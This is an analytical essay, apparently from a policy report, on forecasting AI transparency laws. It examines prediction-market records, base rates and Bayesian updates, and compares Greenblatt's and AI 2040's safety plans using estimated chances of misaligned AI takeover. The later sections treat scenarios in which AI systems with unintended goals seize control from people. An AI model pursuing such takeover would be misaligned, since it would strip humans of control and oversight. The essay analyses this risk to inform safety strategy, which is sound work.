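|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | Soon after it passed, 2024 | About 50% | No | 0.25 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | 20 September 2024 | 26% | No | 0.07 |
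| California AI safety law in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 8 June 2025 | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 13 September 2025 | 52% | Yes | 0.23 |
| New York AI safety bill in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| New York AI safety bill in 2025 | 8 June 2025 | 24% | Yes | 0.58 |
| New York AI safety bill in 2025 | 13 September 2025 | 63% | Yes | 0.14 |
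| Federal moratorium becomes law | No archived forecast | – | No | – |

The earliest prices for the three laws have an average score of 0.35, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The average score for the latest prices is 0.14. Traders did better once legislatures had voted, which is unsurprising because only a governor's decision remained.

The eight scores cover only three outcomes, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The latest prices were on the right side of 50% all three times. If those prices were perfectly calibrated, the probability of that would be 0.74 × 0.52 × 0.63, or about 24%. With coin tosses, it would be 12.5%. The record is therefore about 1.9 times as likely under calibrated prices as under coin tosses. Even this ratio assumes that the three results were independent, which they weren't, because SB 53 grew out of SB 1047 and the final RAISE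 Act borrowed from SB 53.

None of the probabilities in the table is as low as the forecasts for total research transparency. Manifold's 17% for Newsom's signature is close to Kokotajlo's 18% for Plan A, but a single outcome can't show whether 17% was right. In a small market, a price below 10% isn't necessarily evidence that an event is possible at all. In July 2025, ten months after the veto killed the bill, Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* was still at 8%. The market had 16 traders and wasn't due to close until 2029, so hardly anyone had a reason to correct the price.

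### Telling 5% from 15%

Suppose a panel gives 5% to each of a long list of radical policy proposals, and a critic thinks such proposals succeed 15% of the time. A statistical test can show how many of them must reach their deadlines before the record could settle the argument. By the normal approximation, the number is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / (0.15 − 0.05)]² ≈ 43.

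The 1.645 means that the chance of rejecting the panel's 5% when it is correct is at most one in twenty. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the error if the true rate is 15%. The answer, rounded up, is about 45 independent questions. The approximation is rough for rare events, and an exact calculation gives 52. With 52 questions, the panel would expect two or three successes and the critic about eight, and six or more would lead to rejecting the panel's 5%. The figure of sixty questions in the comparison of two forecasters' Brier scores was based on a different standard, odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster.

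Questions about AI policy are rarely independent, so the panel would need more of them. If they came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same group, each group would provide about as much information as 2.3 independent questions, and the panel would need roughly 100 questions instead of 45. Even if three independent proposals a year reached their deadlines, collecting 45 would take fifteen years, which is longer than most people now arguing about Plan A expect to have.

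### Political experts and the Good Judgment Project

There have been so few AI laws that the best evidence comes from forecasts about politics in general. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most of the experts were academics, officials, journalists or analysts who commented on politics or economics for a living. For a typical question, they estimated how likely it was that some quantity, such as a party's share of seats, would go up, go down or stay about the same.

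On average, the experts were barely more accurate than someone who gives each outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward. Specialists were little better at forecasting in their own field than experts from other fields. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily were more accurate than those who explained everything by one big theory.

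Events that Tetlock's experts rated as impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, so an expert's claim that a policy will never happen is much weaker evidence than it sounds. That doesn't mean total research transparency has a 15% chance. It would be an unprecedented law, whereas Tetlock's questions had three outcomes each, and even the least likely one was often fairly ordinary.

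The Good Judgment Project showed that people can make better forecasts. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran it from 2011 to 2015 as part of a tournament organised by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on world affairs, updated their answers as news came in, and received Brier scores. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to short training in probability or to teams, and both raised accuracy. Each year they named the top 2% superforecasters, and about 70% of these remained in the top group the following year. Far fewer would have remained if success had been mostly luck.

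Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. But nearly all the tournament's questions closed within a year, so a superforecaster's record on them is weak evidence of accuracy on a question that closes in 2035.

There is less evidence about longer-range forecasts, and it is less encouraging. The accuracy of Tetlock's experts fell towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead. *Superforecasting* concludes that nobody has shown they can forecast geopolitics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious.

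In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, up to 25 years ahead, of two kinds of rare event: countries acquiring nuclear weapons and countries' borders changing. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise can help over decades on some subjects. A likely reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces a specialist can follow, while borders often change after a sudden political collapse. A law on total research transparency would probably be more like the border changes, since no government has begun anything a specialist could track.

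### Bills that don't exist yet

By September 2024, SB 1047 had passed California's legislature. Forecasters knew its final text, how legislators had voted and the governor's deadline, so they only had to predict whether he would sign it. Most bills fail long before they reach a governor, so a record of predicting signatures measures accuracy only on the last step.

The arithmetic is different for an American law requiring total research transparency by 2035. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that someone introduces a serious bill, a 15% chance that Congress then passes it, and an 80% chance that the president signs it. The overall chance is 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 2.4%. Raising the chance of a signature to 90% brings the total only to 2.7%, but doubling the chance of a serious bill brings it to 4.8%. Forecasts of the earlier AI laws mainly tested judgement about whether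 a passed bill would be signed, which matters least here.

An ordinary base rate doesn't help much with the earlier steps. Only about 2% of bills introduced in Congress become law, but that figure includes thousands that nobody expected to pass and leaves out provisions inside larger bills, such as the moratorium. It also doesn't measure how often an idea becomes a bill.

Some proposals move fast once they appear. About seven weeks after a House committee drafted the moratorium, the Senate was within days of a possible compromise on it. In January 2025, a forecaster would have had no text to read and probably no question to answer. Public forecasting platforms mostly carry questions about proposals that have already attracted attention, so their records can leave out the surprises that matter for a radical measure.

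*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* offers one explanation for such surprises. It argues that most major policy change follows the pattern the economist Milton Friedman described, in which a crisis makes change possible and what governments then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit this pattern poorly, because both came out of ordinary bargaining over a weakened bill, without a disaster to prompt them. Neither law, however, required companies to give up their central trade secrets. In the *AI 2040* scenario, Congress passes an AI transparency act in 2027, but Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the act "doesn't really change the situation".

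If Friedman was right about radical measures, a forecaster should spend less time counting votes and more time estimating how likely an AI crisis is and what governments would do in one. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides evidence of how governments would act in a crisis.

### What people in Washington can foresee

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington are good at judging what is feasible now but bad at judging what will be feasible later. He pointed to political decisions that completely reversed what the same people had said two years earlier. His examples included the Trump administration's change of position on AI regulation and the wartime US-Soviet alliance, which seemed out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union.

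The four laws don't provide a direct test of this. The surviving forecasts come from play-money traders and forum users. Three of the four cases were also decided in Sacramento or Albany rather than Washington. Archived probabilities from congressional staff, lobbyists or officials aren't readily available for any of them.

The moratorium is the only Washington case, and it casts some doubt on the first half of Kokotajlo's claim. Its sponsors were experienced politicians who worked hard for a measure that lost 99 to 1 within weeks. But their public campaign is poor evidence that they expected it to pass, since politicians can also push a proposal to please allies or to get a better deal later.

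The second half of the claim fits New York, where traders in January gave a 25% chance to something that happened within the year. It fits California less well, since the forecast was no worse in January than in September. We don't know what insiders thought in either case. The broader research supports a weaker version of the claim. Nearly everyone gets worse at political forecasting the further ahead they look, and there is no good evidence that people in Washington are worse at it than others.

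Examples of surprising reversals can't show how reliable insiders' forecasts are, because people remember them for being surprising. *Saying that it's unfeasible will tend to make it more unfeasible* gives a similar example, Donald Trump's election in 2016, which many people had ruled out. It also mentions that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given Trump about a 30% chance. The result proved those who said "never" wrong, but events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. A fair test would also count the many proposals that insiders correctly called unrealistic. Ideally, someone would ask the same insiders to forecast many measures, some due within months and others within years, and compare their scores with those of a rule that always predicts no change.

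Until someone does that, Kokotajlo's claim justifies a modest adjustment. Suppose a Senate aide gives total research transparency a 1% chance by 2035, and you think there is a one-in-four chance that the aide's judgment of what is possible will be useless by then, in which case you would say 10%. Your estimate would then be 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 10%, or 3.25%. That is more than triple the aide's estimate, but only about as high as that of the most sceptical *AI 2040* author.

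## The record of disclosure as a starting point

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on insiders or advocates can start from a base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened. No frontier developer has adopted total research transparency, so the simplest base rate is zero. The record is still useful because companies already publish some things and governments have forced other industries to publish more.

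### What the companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and code, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

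The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. These six companies all lost points.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and some of the revised ones are stricter. Four companies new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the drop. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

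Companies have also been slow to keep promises about much smaller disclosures. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report. Google had promised the Biden White House a report on every significant new model, though some people argue that the promise had no deadline.

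Frontier developers are most secretive about what total research transparency would make public. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each met at most three of the 34 indicators on what goes into a model. IBM met all 34, and was the only company to release code that lets outsiders train and run its model. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices matter more than industry-wide pressures. That conclusion is less convincing for frontier developers, because IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million and so gave away much less than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

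Even a perfect score would fall well short of total research transparency. The indicators cover details such as the five largest sources of each type of training data, the cost of the model and an organisation chart. A company could earn all 100 points without disclosing any failed experiments or training runs in progress.

### Developers that publish nearly everything

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes the weights, training data, code, training logs and partly trained versions of its OLMo language models. In some respects this goes further than total research transparency, which would keep the weights and some of the data hidden. Apertus, a model built by Swiss public universities, is similarly open. The transparency index only scores companies, so it leaves out developers like these.

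None of them is at the frontier, mainly because they have much less money. The larger version of Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and learned from about six trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

a little over 1% of the 10²⁶ at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia pledged Ai2 $152 million over five years. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars a year.

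Openness puts a developer at a disadvantage. If it publishes its training data, it has to avoid data it has no right to share, and rivals can copy its improvements immediately, so investors have little reason to pay for them. But the fact that Ai2 is behind the frontier doesn't prove that openness would keep a company behind, since a nonprofit with Ai2's budget would be behind even if it kept everything secret.

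Companies may also disclose less as they become more successful. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and a description of its training data in 2020, but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Counting Ai2 as a case of adoption gives a base rate above zero, but that rate applies to organisations with few commercial secrets to lose.

### What the new state laws require

Three American states have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets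 fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

None of these laws requires companies to publish their training code, methods or experiments. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. A forecaster could count the three laws as recent successes for AI transparency, but only for a kind that lets companies keep their research secret.

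### What METR could see and publish

METR, an evaluation organisation, has seen much more than the public has. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. None of the four had the right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could redact non-public information about itself, and could withdraw partway through without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither central nor solidly defensible.

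In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how this worked. METR had to show that each question bore directly on the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss what the companies had said. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

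METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn was more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They saw data on training computation, internal models' test scores and forecasts for a future model. METR could publish its estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but not its estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of what might slow progress down. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

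The access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Readers learned of the disagreement, though they couldn't see all the evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, gives the company's general reasons for secrecy. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A British parliamentary committee wrote to the company in November about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, refusing to give the committee the unredacted report but accepting that this makes METR's work hard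 for others to verify.

That refusal is strong evidence against voluntary adoption. METR described its access to Anthropic as unprecedented, yet the company wouldn't show a legislature what it had shown METR. The refusal is weaker evidence about whether companies will be forced to disclose, because such secrecy can annoy lawmakers who have the power to end it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Even if the subpoena succeeded, Congress would not have to publish the evidence.

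### When governments overrode secrecy

Governments have often made companies, and sometimes each other, disclose things they wanted to hide. The table compares four cases.

| Mandate | Trigger | Time taken | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities disclosure | The 1929 stock market crash | About three and a half years to the Securities Act of 1933 | Designs, formulas and, with the regulator's permission, parts of contracts |
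| Toxics Release Inventory | The gas leak at Bhopal, India, in December 1984 | 22 months to the law, about four and a half years to public data | Production methods, and a chemical's exact name if it was a valid trade secret |
| Reporting of clinical trials | A 2004 lawsuit accusing GlaxoSmithKline of hiding studies of an antidepressant in children | Three years to the 2007 law, more than twelve to the full rules | Patients' records, manufacturing methods and most early-stage trials |
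| INF Treaty inspections | Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, and American plans to match them | Six years of interrupted talks, 1981–87 | Warhead designs and most of the missile technology |

The three domestic laws required companies to disclose results but not methods. Investors learned what a company earned, and neighbours of a chemical plant learned how many pounds of benzene it released each year, but companies didn't have to explain how they made their products or how their plants worked. The clinical trial rules come closest to covering research, since companies have to register a trial when it starts and report the results even if the drug fails, but they don't have to publish the laboratory work that produced the drug.

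The laws also built on disclosure that already existed. The economist George Benston found in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) that about 62% of the New York Stock Exchange companies he studied had been publishing their sales before federal law required it. New Jersey passed a right-to-know law on chemicals in 1983, before the Bhopal disaster. Congress had ordered a registry of some drug trials in 1997, and medical journals did much to fill it by announcing in 2004 that they would stop publishing unregistered trials. The number of registered trials rose by 73% between May and October 2005. Frontier AI has no comparable practice for a law to extend, except among developers like Ai2. It also has no gatekeeper that companies need as much as drug researchers need journals.

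The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, is the nearest precedent for Plan A. It shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for up to 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors were stationed outside a private company's plant in Utah. They measured what left the factories but had no right to roam inside. Each side could also remove the warhead's nuclear device and the guidance system before destroying a missile. The public could read how many missiles each side had declared, but not the inspectors' reports. These arrangements are much closer to filtered transparency than to total research transparency.

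A mandate doesn't guarantee disclosure either. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American rules. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% in total. If AI companies released their research at similar rates, they would fail any test that required them to release "nearly all" of it.

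All four cases are successes, so they make mandates look more likely than they are. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect drug companies' trade secrets. A bill to make gas companies name the chemicals they use in fracking has been introduced in Congress several times since 2009 but has never passed. Nobody has a full list of such failures, so the share of serious proposals that succeed is unknown.

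The delays also matter because Kokotajlo's median date for AI taking over AI research is around 2028. If a disaster in late 2027 led to a law as quickly as Bhopal did, the law would pass in the second half of 2029, and the first data might not appear until 2032.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

An event that has never happened can still happen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate its probability, now called the rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

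(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start. After n failures, a value of p deserves weight in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability it gave to that run of failures. The average value of p is then

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

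The result depends on what counts as a trial. None of five frontier developers adopted total research transparency in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If each year at each company is a trial, and we assume for simplicity that all five were active throughout, there were 20 trials without an adoption, and the rule gives 1/22, or 4.5%. If each year for the industry as a whole is a trial, there were only four, and the rule gives 1/6, or 17%.

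The 4.5% is the chance that a particular company will open its research next year, and the 17% is the chance that the industry will. Counting company-years makes sense for voluntary openness, since each company decides for itself. For a law that binds all five companies, it overstates the evidence, because one decision by Congress not to act would count as five failures.

Both figures cover a single year. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m / (n + m + 1). Four industry-years without adoption therefore imply a 9/14, or 64%, chance of adoption in the nine years from 2027 to 2035. Hardly anyone who follows AI policy would believe that. The estimate is so high because the rule starts from a 50% chance of adoption in the first year, and four years of data are too few to correct for that.

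Congress has made companies disclose many things since the Securities Act, but it doesn't seem to have ever made an industry publish nearly all its research. Those 93 years without a success, from 1934 to 2026, give a chance of 9/103, or about 9%, that Congress will do so for some industry by the end of 2035. If someone divided the economy into 30 industries (an invented number) and counted each separately, there would be 2,790 industry-years without a success, and the chance for any one industry would be about 0.3%.

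| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A year of the frontier AI industry | 4 | 64% |
| A year of Congress, for any industry | 93 | 9% |
| A year of one industry among 30 | 2,790 | 0.3% |

The middle figure, 9%, is the most useful because it draws on a long record without treating 30 industries as 30 separate experiments. It still has to be reduced, since the first industry to face such a law might not be AI. AI is the only industry for which anyone prominent is now proposing one, so it seems reasonable to give it about half of the 9%. That makes roughly 4% for an American law requiring total research transparency from AI companies by the end of 2035. The choice of half is a judgement, and another forecaster could defend any share from a quarter to nearly all.

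### Updating on the 2026 elections

A base rate ignores recent news, so a forecaster has to adjust it. The simplest way is to use odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

As with the proxy questions, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability of the news if it isn't.

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. President Trump will therefore face an opposition Congress for the last two years of his term (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Democrats have called AI a top priority and may need only four Republican senators to pass a bill. Candidates backed by AI safety groups did well, and the industry's own campaign groups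 did badly. Hashim expects a law in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved.

The case for a large update on total research transparency is much weaker. The law Hashim expects would rely on testing and approval, which don't require a company to publish its research, and Trump would have to sign it. The new Congress ends in January 2029, and most of the period up to 2035 comes after that. Hashim also doubts that AI decided many votes, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* says it is unclear how lawmakers will use their new power.

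A likelihood ratio of 1.3 seems about right. This is a judgement, and no data set produced it. It means that a Democratic victory on this scale was 1.3 times as likely in futures where the United States adopts total research transparency by 2035 as in futures where it doesn't. The base rate of 4% corresponds to odds of 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042. The new odds are

0.042 × 1.3 ≈ 0.054,

which is a probability of 0.054/1.054, or about 5%.

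A sceptic using a ratio of 1.1 would get 4.4%, and an enthusiast using 2 would get 7.7%. These differences are small compared with the gap between 0.3% and 64% that came from the choice of unit, so most of the time spent on this estimate is better spent on the base rate.

The same news justifies a much bigger change in other forecasts. Suppose someone thought a federal law requiring tests of frontier models had a 30% chance of passing in 2027, and raised that to 50% after the election. The odds would have gone from 0.43 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If the law then passes, anyone revising the 5% will already have counted part of its effect when they updated on the election.

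## Ryan Greenblatt's plans and the choice of where to put effort

A 5% chance of total research transparency might justify either dropping the idea or working on it full time, depending on how much the work would help if that transparency happened and what else the same people could do.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a comparison of this kind nine months before *AI 2040* appeared. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he describes five futures and considers which ones safety work should prepare for, given how likely and dangerous each is. The danger is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend take control from people.

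### Plans ordered by political will

Greenblatt orders the futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. More political will gives developers more lead time, which is the time they can spend on safety before competition forces them to move ahead. *AI 2040* uses the same letters for different plans.

| Letter | Greenblatt's plans, October 2025 | *AI 2040*'s plans, July 2026 |
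|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation buys about ten years for safety work | A verified international slowdown with total research transparency |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety |
| C | The leading company uses a lead of two to nine months | The leading company slows by at least a month; C+ adds domestic regulation |
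| D | A small team inside a company does what it can with little computing power | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Companies race with less than 1% for safety |

Greenblatt's own Plan A requires an international agreement but not open research, so a deal that kept every algorithm secret could qualify. Total research transparency could therefore be less likely than his Plan A, but it must be at least as likely as the Plan A in *AI 2040*, which requires it.

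Greenblatt's 2025 estimates of takeover risk don't apply to the plans in *AI 2040* either. In 2025 he put the risk at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* (2026), an essay by the head of a think tank, reports his figures for the *AI 2040* plans as about 19% for Plan A and 45% for Plan D. Quoting 7% for *AI 2040*'s Plan A would understate the newer estimate by almost two-thirds.

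Greenblatt has a strong forecasting record. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* mentions that he placed second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. But that contest tested predictions about a single year of AI news, and nobody's estimate of the probability of AI takeover has yet been tested against an outcome.

### Probability times improvement

Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go to Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies have a critical part to play. The reasoning behind such a conclusion can be written as a formula. Suppose path i has probability pᵢ, and people who find themselves on it have a chance sᵢ of avoiding takeover. The overall chance of avoiding takeover is then

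p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …,

with one term for every path. Someone can raise this total by improving the outcome on one path, which gains

pᵢ × (improvement in sᵢ),

or by making a better path more likely at the expense of a worse one, which gains

(probability moved) × (sᵢ − sⱼ),

where i is the better path and j the worse. Technical researchers mostly do the former and campaigners the latter.

Plan D scores well on the formula for technical work because it is both likely and dangerous. Greenblatt gave it a 28% chance in his odds for *AI 2040*'s plans. With a 45% risk of takeover, it contributes 0.28 × 45, or 12.6 percentage points, to the overall risk. Plan A, with a 3–15% chance and a 19% risk, contributes between 0.6 and 2.9 points. Eliminating the risk under Plan A would therefore reduce the overall risk by no more than cutting the risk under Plan D by a quarter.

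Plan E is even more dangerous, but almost nobody would use the research in that scenario. For Plan E, Greenblatt advises trying to raise political will instead.

Greenblatt favoured work on C and D in 2025, then helped write a scenario recommending Plan A. These positions are compatible because the advice is for different people. A government that can choose its plan only needs to compare the outcomes, not forecast its own decision. A researcher at an AI company doesn't control that decision, so they have to prepare for the plans the government is likely to choose.

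Campaigners are in between. The head of the think tank objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed when people could try to raise it, and suggests that American AI governance, which has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, should have at least as many advocates as researchers. The think tank does this sort of advocacy, an interest its head admits. The objection is fair as far as the formula goes, because making greater political will more likely can be worth as much as improving an outcome. But the formula can't show how much more likely an extra advocate would make it.

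### Lifland's estimates of the outcomes

Using the formula for campaigning requires an estimate of how each path would end. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates from the supplement "Comparing Possible Plans", which assume the world starts attempting each plan in early 2029. The last column shows the formula's results for these estimates.

| Path in *AI 2040* | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Gain from moving one point of probability from this path to Plan A |
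|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 72% | 42% | – |
| Plan B | 50% | 25% | 0.22 points |
| Plan C+ | 45% | 25% | 0.27 points |
| Plan C | 40% | 20% | 0.32 points |
| Plan D | 25% | 10% | 0.47 points |

The gap between Plans A and D mostly reflects how much safety work each would allow. Lifland expects the time between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over to be about six years under Plan A and about one year under Plan D. Researchers would do a million person-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 under Plan D.

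Suppose a campaign makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely. With a 72% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A and 25% under Plan D, the overall chance rises by 0.01 × (72 − 25), or 0.47 points. If Plan D is 40% likely, a researcher could match that by raising the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D by 0.47/0.40, or about 1.2 points, from 25% to 26.2%. If Plan D is 25% likely, as Lifland estimates, the researcher would need to raise that chance by 1.9 points.

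The gain also depends on which plan the probability comes from. A campaign for total research transparency might persuade a government that would otherwise have regulated its companies more mildly, in which case the probability comes from Plan C+ and the gain is only 0.27 points. Moving a point from Plan D to Plan C+ gains 0.20, so a campaigner who can move 2.4 points towards ordinary domestic regulation does about as much good as one who moves one point from Plan D to Plan A. Campaigning for ordinary regulation may therefore be an easier way to get the same benefit for people who find total research transparency appealing but unlikely.

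Lifland is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D, but he is not confident in the precise figures. The other authors support that ranking. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D.

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree much more about the size of the gap. The gap is 26 points in Greenblatt's estimates, so moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A gains 0.26 points. In Kokotajlo's estimates it is 60 points or more, so the same shift gains at least 0.60 points.

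These gaps could all overstate what a campaign achieves. Governments able to agree on Plan A would probably be unusually alert and competent, and might have handled other plans better than average too. If a third of Lifland's 47-point gap comes from the quality of those governments rather than the plan, moving one percentage point of probability to Plan A gains about 0.31 of a point.

### When the odds of Plan A matter

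The value of preparing for Plan A depends heavily on whether its odds are 3% or 15%. Suppose an engineer works out how the opaque and transparent databases would function, and this improves the outcome of Plan A by five points. The expected gain is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 points using the most sceptical author's estimate and 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points using the most hopeful author's.

If a campaigner can move one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the gain is 0.47 points whether Plan A goes from 3% to 4% or from 15% to 16%, so the disagreement over how likely Plan A is doesn't matter here. The gain depends on the gap between the two plans' outcomes, and Greenblatt and Kokotajlo differ on that gap by a factor of more than two.

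That assumes it is as easy to add a percentage point to a low probability as to a higher one, which may not be true. If a campaign instead raises the odds of Plan A by a tenth, 3% becomes about 3.3% and 15% becomes about 16.3%. If all the added probability comes from Plan D, the campaign is worth 0.14 points in the first case and 0.59 in the second. Its value therefore depends again on the disputed probability of Plan A, because someone who thinks Plan A is nearly hopeless will usually also think it is hard to make more likely.

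The odds of Plan A hardly matter to a technical researcher who is improving Plan D. Raising them from 3% to 15% might lower the odds of Plan D by at most twelve points, from 40% to 28%. A five-point improvement to Plan D's outcome would then be worth 1.4 points instead of 2, which is still almost twice the most optimistic estimate for the engineer's work on Plan A.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

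The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of takeover are a poor basis for public policy. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, derive the probability from a reliable model, as astronomers can partly do for asteroid strikes, or rely on personal judgement. Only personal judgement is available for the extinction of humanity by AI, because there are no similar events and no such model.

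People's estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2022 persuasion tournament, in which a quarter of the AI experts put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the superforecasters put it at 0.38% or less.

Track records also can't settle who is right about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. An observer would need about a hundred million questions with a logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. These numbers are so large partly because the thought experiment spreads true probabilities evenly from 0 to 100%, so the two forecasters give different answers on only one question in a hundred.

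Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, and that "an expert felt that the risk was 10%" isn't one. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using such forecasts. On that view, a foundation may use Lifland's figures to choose between grants, but Congress shouldn't cite them as the reason for making companies publish their trade secrets.

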